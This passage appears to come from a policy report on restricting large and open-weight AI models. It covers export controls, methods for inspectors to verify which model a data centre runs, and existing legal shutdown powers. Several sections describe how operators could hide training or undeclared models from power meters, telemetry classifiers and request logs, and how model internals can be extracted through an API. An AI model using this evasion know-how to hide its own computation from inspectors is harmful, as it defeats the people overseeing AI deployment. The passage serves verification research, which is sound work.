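The NTIA warned that once an open model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability from all open models. It was also wary of fixed parameter thresholds, because Llama 3 8B soon beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, despite being too small to meet the threshold in Biden's order.

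The United States has refrained from restricting open weights since then. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration moved to rescind the rule that May. In 2025 officials considered putting Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist and requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who wanted lighter regulation blocked these plans, but Kimi K3 prompted officials to revive them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House framework of August 2026 nevertheless left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes it as voluntary and meant for closed ones. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted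 the Chinese developers, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes limits on government purchases and technical defences against distillation instead.

China has proposed export controls that come closer to a parameter limit. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft published on 16 October 2026 would cover advanced AI models, with thresholds that include 10^26 FLOP of computing, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. Kimi K3 is over the parameter threshold and V4 Pro is under it.

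Unlike an operating ban, the draft would restrict the transfer of weights abroad. People in China could still run the models, and foreigners could still use some of them over the internet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a duty to register exports in advance took effect immediately, even for exports already under way. It is less clear what counts as exporting a model. Publishing weights under a licence that anyone abroad can accept might count. If so, Beijing could stop the next Kimi model before its release, but it could not retrieve the copies of Kimi K3 already overseas.

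### Is partial enforcement worth having?

A ban can reduce the use of downloadable models without reaching every copy. Staff or server bills could reveal that a bank or hospital was running a trillion-parameter model, and such institutions are unlikely to risk prosecution for a slightly better model. Ending paid use would also remove income that helps fund the next open model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a milder proposal to allow any model onto the American market if it passes safety tests. This would still rely on commercial providers being visible to regulators, but would not ban models for their size.

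Opponents reply that the people who would give up the model are the least dangerous ones. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company investigated it by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, because hosted models had blocked the work. If a ban had covered that model, Hugging Face would have had to break the law or find a worse tool, while a criminal with a copy would have kept using it. The Atlantic Council also asks what a ban on Chinese models would mean for an American company running one on its own servers, or for an improved version hosted in Europe. A parameter limit would settle the first case, because it applies regardless of where a model came from, but it would not apply to a server in Europe unless European governments agreed.

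Which side is right depends on how much computing the feared harm needs. Running thousands of agents at once takes many servers, and a government that controls the clouds and the commercial providers could make that difficult. A single attacker needs much less computing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone could do that with one server, or by renting computing for a few days under a false name. A ban on running the model would come too late to stop such an attacker unless the government had prevented the model's publication.

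## How could inspectors tell which model a data centre is running?

Inspectors with access to a server and the model's weights could probably confirm which model is running and count its parameters. An undeclared server would be much harder to find. Satellites can pick out data centres with about 10,000 or more AI chips, but Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, runs on 16. Inspectors would need to find the machines, tell inference from other work, and show that the model being run is under the limit. Researchers have tested methods for each task, mostly on single chips or open-weight models, but nobody appears to have tried a complete scheme on a working data centre.

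### Finding the machines

Inspectors could start with a register of AI chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposal to make owners report each chip they hold, transfer or scrap. New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to its data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such registers as feasible in the near term.

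Inspectors could also use a chip's response time to help verify its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. This only helps if most chips can answer these challenges, and older hardware outside the register would remain a weak point.

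Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all as good as an H100, they could run some 60,000 copies of Large 4. Most are probably doing ordinary commercial work, but an inspector could not show that.

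Without records, inspectors have to look for the buildings. They can recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The first three rows of the table are based on Koopmanschap and Barten. The last row and the number of copies follow from the 16 chips that Large 4 needs.

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Copies of Large 4 it could run |
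|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on a small building | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | about 60 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | ordinary air conditioning, on a 12-metre container | 6 |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | nothing distinctive | 1 |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts in its electricity records, but that load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. A load of 100 kilowatts could come from any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

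These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. If somebody is hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They worry that detection will fail in future, as dangerous training needs less computing. A ban on operating models would have that problem immediately, because running a model already takes so little computing. Their analysis also leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors, which are enough to run a model at the 500-million-parameter limit.

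For small sites, inspectors would depend on sales records and whistleblowers. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. Small sites have fewer employees who could report a violation, but one is enough. For example, an engineer who knows that their bank is running a banned model can report the exact server. Whistleblowers are less likely to expose a government programme whose staff are vetted for secrecy, and they cannot expose somebody working alone.

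Six of the eight sets let inspectors act on a tip through challenge inspections, in which they can demand access to a site they suspect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access can often replace them. This holds once inspectors know where the data centre is.

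### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Inspectors can easily test an operator's claim that a certain server is running a certain model, because they can examine that server. The claim that nobody in a country is running a model above the limit is harder to test, because it covers every server there, including those that inspectors don't know about, and each inspection can rule out a violation on only one server.

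The same difficulty arises inside a declared data centre. A test may show that the declared model is running without showing that nothing else is. One idea is to measure the electricity and check that the declared work accounts for all of it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

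The inspector's meter shows only the total power. The energy per operation varies with the kind of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of computation. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, researchers calculated that in the worst case a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It is an upper bound, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

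If inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the bound fell to 0.059. This big improvement might be good enough for a training ban, since a large training run needs thousands of chips for months. It is less reassuring for an operating ban, because Large 4 needs only 16 chips to run. If the same figure held for a site with 10,000 chips, up to 590 chips' worth of work could go unexplained.

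### Telling inference from other work

A training ban like the MIRI agreement's depends on telling training from inference. Under an operating ban, identifying the type of workload only lets inspectors rule out machines that are doing other work, such as rendering films or simulating the weather. They still have to find out which model the remaining machines are running.

Cloud companies could do a rough version of this sorting with data they already hold for billing, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Nvidia's chips also report measurements such as power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training. It was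 right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time against the hardest disguises, which were of kinds it had not seen before. The method also depends on the operator being unable to falsify the readings, and the chips lack the hardware protections needed to prevent that.

Inspectors could avoid that assumption by using their own sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, which never happens during inference. Under the hardest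 disguise they tried, detection of training fell to 48–88 percent, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98 percent.

The 17 models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, and the classifier put them all in the same class when they were running. It was meant to do this, so the experiment provides no evidence that a current probe can measure a model's size.

A meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use has a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. Using two meter readings a second, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The power data were simulated, and other loads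 with a similar rhythm also set off the software. Inference had no steady rhythm in the simulation, because requests constantly joined and left the queue. Such a meter might therefore detect secret training, but not the serving of a banned model.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the method closest to what an operating ban needs. The inspector records the current a chip draws while doing its declared work, and software then flags any current that looks different. The method needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson tested it on one H200 GPU running a model of 168 million parameters. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

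In principle, this check could also flag an undeclared larger model, and there is some indirect evidence that it could. When Kimpson left the prompt-reading stage out of the reference recording, the monitor flagged all the work in that stage, although the model was the same. But every AI workload in the experiment used a model of the same size, so nobody knows whether the monitor would detect a trillion-parameter model running in place of a declared 400-billion-parameter one.

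The check also depends heavily on the reference recording. In a side experiment, a monitor using a short reference from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. If the reference included forbidden work, the monitor could later miss such work without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would need to witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. The monitor would also need to raise far fewer false alarms. It raised one in 8.8 chip-hours, a rate that would produce more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips, although a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate.

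Memory indicates a model's size more directly than power does. Even at one bit per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 125 gigabytes, and one H100 chip holds 80. An inspector who confirms that an H100 is not linked to other chips can therefore rule out that it is running a trillion-parameter model at a practical speed. Full memory does not show that a model is large, because a server may be holding several small models or many users' conversations. Memory is no help in enforcing a limit of 500 million parameters, since that many could fit in 63 megabytes.

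### Comparing a service with the declared model

If an operator declares that its service runs a particular model with 120 billion parameters, an inspector with a trusted copy of that model can put the same prompts to both and compare the answers. Because models choose their words partly at random, the inspector collects several answers to each prompt and uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed this approach. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), it found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. About ten answers per prompt were enough to detect the differences.

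*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers. On questions from two benchmarks, what one reseller sold as GPT-5 gave answers that were statistically different from those of the official service. The test is cheap enough for routine use. Another method, described in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), needs only ordinary chat requests and a few hundred tokens of output.

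A mismatch does not show that the hidden model is larger, because the operator may have compressed the declared model or added its own instructions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research in which such tests missed compression about half the time. Those misses would matter to a customer who had paid for the full model, but not to an inspector enforcing a parameter limit, which applies equally to both versions.

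A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass covers only the answers tested and does not certify that the service is honest. All these tests examine only what the service sends to the tester, so they would not detect a much larger model that the same data centre may be running for its own staff.

### Re-running a sample of requests

Inspectors can learn more if the operator keeps a log of requests and answers. They can pick some requests at random, run them again on trusted hardware with the declared weights, and compare the results with the logged answers. Some answers will differ even if the operator ran the declared model, because chips round numbers slightly differently and this occasionally changes a word. *DiFR* (2025) found that over 98 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three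 plausible alternatives. Answers from a different model would depart from this pattern much more often.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the operator also saves a compact fingerprint of the values inside the model as it generates an answer. Checking the fingerprint is much faster than generating the answer, and in the experiments the check always detected a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that methods like these work only for someone who has the weights, the full text of the request and the random seed that the service used. Customers of a closed model don't have access to its weights, but an inspector with legal powers could get all three.

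Inspectors would need a complete log, because otherwise the operator could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The devices would compute hashes of all the traffic, and the inspectors would keep the hashes. Later, the inspectors could choose some of the hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where the computation would be re-run. If the operator had altered the data, it would no longer match the hashes.

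Inspectors would need surprisingly few checks:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The same checks would almost certainly miss a single breach among billions of records.

Cankaya and colleagues have a design but no working device. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Even a perfect version would only make it hard to get the results of hidden work out through the monitored cables. It would not stop the work itself, and inspectors would still have to make sure that the data centre had no other connections.

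### Counting parameters without handing over the weights

The most direct way to learn a model's size is to count its parameters, which an inspector can do without taking a copy of the weights. The inspector and the operator could examine a computer together, disconnect it from every network and load the weights. A short program would print the parameter count and a hash of the file, and they would then wipe the machine. Re-running a sample of requests with the same file would show whether it was the model in service. For a model now below the limit, the inspector would also need the training records.

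Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that outsiders, including the machine's owner, cannot read or alter. It can sign a statement identifying the model it has loaded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that using this method on recent Nvidia chips reduced throughput by less than 3 percent for a service with many simultaneous users. The inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, so in a treaty with China, the Chinese side would have to accept an American company's signature. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the method does not extend to the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

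A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both kinds of trust. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the secret numbers involved. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes such a system, built for a DeepSeek model. These proofs normally fix the dimensions of the network, so they could also establish its size.

However, these proofs are slow to produce. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 803 seconds per proof and that its own method took about a tenth of a second, but the faster method does not prove that the whole calculation was correct. *FlashProve-Next* describes a more basic problem, which is that full zero-knowledge systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses different arithmetic from the real service. On long answers the two versions' outputs can diverge,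 and then an honest company cannot produce a valid proof. For now, counting parameters on a disconnected computer looks far more practical.

### Estimating size from outside

An inspector without access to the weights can try to estimate a model's size through its public interface. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described the first attack to extract exact internal details of commercial models this way. The attack recovered the hidden dimension, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token. At its last step, the model turns these numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A model with a hidden dimension of 1,024 can produce only 1,024 independent patterns of scores, so someone who collects enough scores can work out the dimension. For less than $20, the attack recovered the entire last layer of two small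 OpenAI models, ada and babbage, whose hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. It also recovered the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

For a dense model, the hidden dimension leads to the size through a rule of thumb:

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × (hidden dimension)²

For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288, the formula for estimating parameters from these two numbers gives 174 billion, close to the true 175 billion. But the interface did not reveal the number of layers, and the formula undercounts the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model because it includes only one expert per layer.

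Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, also estimate the number of layers, partly from how long a service takes to produce its first token. They tested their method, NightVision, on 32 open models whose sizes they could look up. For models above three billion parameters, its size estimates were within 53 percent of the true size. With an error that large, an estimate of one trillion parameters could mean a true size of 650 billion or 2.1 trillion. Price and speed are no better as a guide. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Epoch AI's estimates based on them have an acknowledged uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

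Inspectors could also test how much of certain famous books a model has memorised. Almost all large models are trained on the same ones, and a small model has too few parameters to memorise as much of them. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) calculates a model's minimum size from how well it can continue such texts. This minimum can help show that a model is over the limit but not that it is under, because a large model may have memorised less than it could.

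Estimates like these could help a regulator decide which companies to inspect first. They are too uncertain to justify shutting down a model anywhere near the limit. They also cannot help with a model that has no public interface.

### Chips that refuse unapproved work

Inspectors would have less to do if chips enforced the rules themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which the licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that up, it shuts down or slows down until the owner gets another key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button", because a national or international authority could stop issuing keys.

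According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, and it has a trusted execution environment. But a tamper-resistant mechanism for enforcing a licence on the chip does not yet exist. Designers have proposed a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in with the AI chip, that would monitor every instruction and data transfer. A version in firmware (the chip's built-in software) could come sooner but would be less secure. Either way, manufacturers would have to include the mechanism in future chips, so the millions already sold would not have it.

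Licences that ration computation would also be a poor way to enforce a parameter limit. Large 4 performs about 98 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 120 billion parameters performs 240 billion, so a quota would restrict the smaller model more, even though a trillion-parameter limit allows it. The chip would instead have to measure the size of the model it was loading, or compare the model's hash with a list of approved ones. The list would need constant updating, because every fine-tuned copy has a different hash.

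*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special chips could report how many parameters a model had during training, which inspectors would need to know to enforce a rule against pruning. It acknowledges that the chips could provide no information about data centres that don't use them. Whoever issued the chips' licences could also switch off another country's data centres, so few governments would buy the chips unless they had a share in that decision.

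### What inspectors would get to see

Developers have good reason to fear inspections, because a model's weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and an inspector could carry them out on a portable drive. Counting the parameters on a disconnected computer would reveal only the model's size, which is much less sensitive and which many developers of open-weight models already publish. There is a strong case for requiring companies that sell access to large models to allow at least this count.

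Sensors could expose confidential information, even though a current probe does not read any files. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a network's structure and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. A regulator would have to guard the raw recordings or have a sealed device analyse them on the spot and report only the result.

Users' privacy is the main argument against re-running logged requests, since the log contains people's medical questions, legal problems and source code. Ansari observes that checking individual requests affects privacy in a way that checking a training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, inspectors receive only hashes, and the secure facility checks the text without showing it to them. The operator can verify that nothing else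 leaves through the inspectors' line. But the operator would have to keep every conversation for as long as the agreement required, including those it would otherwise delete. A regulator could reduce the harm by keeping logs for a few weeks and checking them often, but it would then miss anything that came to light after the logs were deleted.

Military data centres are the hardest case because inspectors could learn what a country's forces use AI for and how much computing they have. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse questions of sovereignty, but note that these may stop an agreement before any technical limit does. Exempting military sites would be simple but would leave out some of the operators with the strongest reasons to keep a banned model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the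 same. As a compromise, inspectors could count the parameters of the models at declared military sites without seeing any requests sent to them. They would learn the size of each model they were shown, but would have to take the government's word that there were no others.

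## What legal powers to take a trained model out of use already exist?

American and European authorities have several powers to take a trained model out of use, but none depends on the model's size. Regulators can act when they find a security risk, a misuse of personal data or a breach of a specific duty, and a government department can refuse to buy a product it does not trust. Authorities have used two of these powers to take a leading chatbot away from the public, through an Italian data-protection order in 2023 and the US export-control order of June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the US government a more direct power, is still a bill.

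| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | What the authority can order | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | a national-security risk from an export | a licence for each export, including some releases to foreigners in the US | 20 years in prison, plus fines | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | a "necessary and appropriate" measure | restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | none known |
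| Deletion orders | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | an unfair or deceptive practice | deletion of data and of models built on it | over $50,000 per violation | several small models since 2019 |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 58 | national data-protection authorities | unlawful handling of personal data | a limit or ban on processing the data | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million | ChatGPT, 2023; DeepSeek, 2025 |
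| Supply-chain exclusion | the Pentagon | a finding of supply-chain risk | removal from its systems and from contractors' work for it | loss of contracts | Anthropic, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | US Department of Homeland Security | a "covered incident" | an end to inference or access, or a full shutdown | $20 million a day | not in force |

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. It can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The order Anthropic received on 12 June was such a letter,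 and it was the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

Commerce gave two legal grounds for its order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is much narrower than the order, which required a licence for every foreign person, including citizens of US allies.

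The bigger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A foreign customer who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring such use under export controls. This suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

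Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defence Commerce might offer, that giving a foreign laboratory access to Fable 5 might amount to handing over the technology because the laboratory could distil its own model from it. However, the regulations let an American company give a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Distillation takes similar effort, so it is hard to see why the law should treat it more strictly.

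Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on any access to it. Controls on weights fit the law best, but for a hosted model they would affect only the developer's foreign staff. Some outputs, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology because the regulations cover information necessary to use controlled items. A ban on all foreign access also depends on the argument that the developer's safeguards are too weak to stop the dangerous outputs, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

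No court is known to have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. A week later Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order's withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide.

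Commerce still claims the power. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the letter had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Several committee members objected to making policy through private letters. Anthropic has since asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

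A deliberate violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Even a lawful export order does not restrict American customers or staff, so it does not ban a model's operation.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

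Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for three kinds of measure. The first is compliance with the provider's duties under the Act, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. The second is action to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The third is restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, which has no specific condition beyond the general test for all three, that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would probably need to show a breach or a serious risk that milder measures could not fix, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

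The procedure is slower than the one Anthropic faced in June. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", in which a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Unless the matter is urgent, the provider has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. No withdrawal or recall under Article 93 is known.

A recall would also work poorly on an open-weight model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it or disabling it. Mistral could stop distributing the weights of Mistral Large 4 in Europe but could not disable downloaded copies. A withdrawal from the EU market also would not stop a provider from serving customers elsewhere.

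Under Article 111, providers that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The delay covers Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, but not Large 4, released in October 2026. Article 111 contains no rule on whether the Commission could withdraw an older model before August 2027 if it found a serious risk. The Commission could not easily rely on a breach of duties that do not yet bind the provider.

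### FTC orders to delete models

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It has required several companies to destroy models as well as the data they had wrongly obtained, on the reasoning that a company should not keep the benefit of breaking the law. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, already covered algorithms derived from the data. Three later cases involved working products:

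- Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2021 the FTC required it to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the facial data it had taken without consent, and the models it had built with users' photos.
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight and collected their data without proper parental consent. In 2022 it agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and paid $1.5 million.
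- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2023 it agreed to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

The Rite Aid order came closest of these to a full shutdown because it combined deletion with a ban on future use. But the ban applied to one company and one purpose, so other shops could keep using the same technology.

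A company that breaks a final order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of disobedience can count as a separate violation. The FTC relies largely on the company's own sworn statement that it has deleted everything, so hidden copies remain a problem. These three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a developer that fought it.

No deletion order against a large language model is known. If the FTC used the wording of its earlier orders, a small amount of unlawful data could require the deletion of an entire model, because developers cannot reliably remove what one source contributed to the weights. The developer could then train a replacement of the same size on lawful data, whereas a parameter limit that covered the original would also ban the replacement, regardless of its training data.

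### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Article 58 of the GDPR lets national authorities temporarily or permanently ban an organisation from processing personal data. Italy's authority used this power against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on people's data, had not informed them properly and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

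Service resumed on 28 April, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI announced no change to the model. As with Fable 5 three years later, a regulator forced a model offline and then accepted changes to the service around it.

The same authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. The order applied only to the company's own handling of data, so Italians could still download R1 and run it themselves.

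### The Pentagon's ban as a purchaser

Anthropic's contracts let the Pentagon use Claude for many military purposes, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

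Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The court also found that the designation did not satisfy 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which is about sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court added that the Pentagon was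 free to choose another supplier.

In the second case, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 by two votes to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), that statute also covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued from the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" that Congress meant hostile acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor for enforcing contract terms the government disliked.

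The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, for which it had set a 180-day limit, and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

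A purchaser's ban takes a model out of use only where the purchaser has control. Everyone else could keep using Claude, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The California case also showed that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running inside a national-security system, so a shutdown order addressed to Anthropic alone might leave those copies running.

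### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a power designed for such cases, which it would exercise through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

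The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

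The cost threshold can be turned into FLOP. If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, then $100 million buys:

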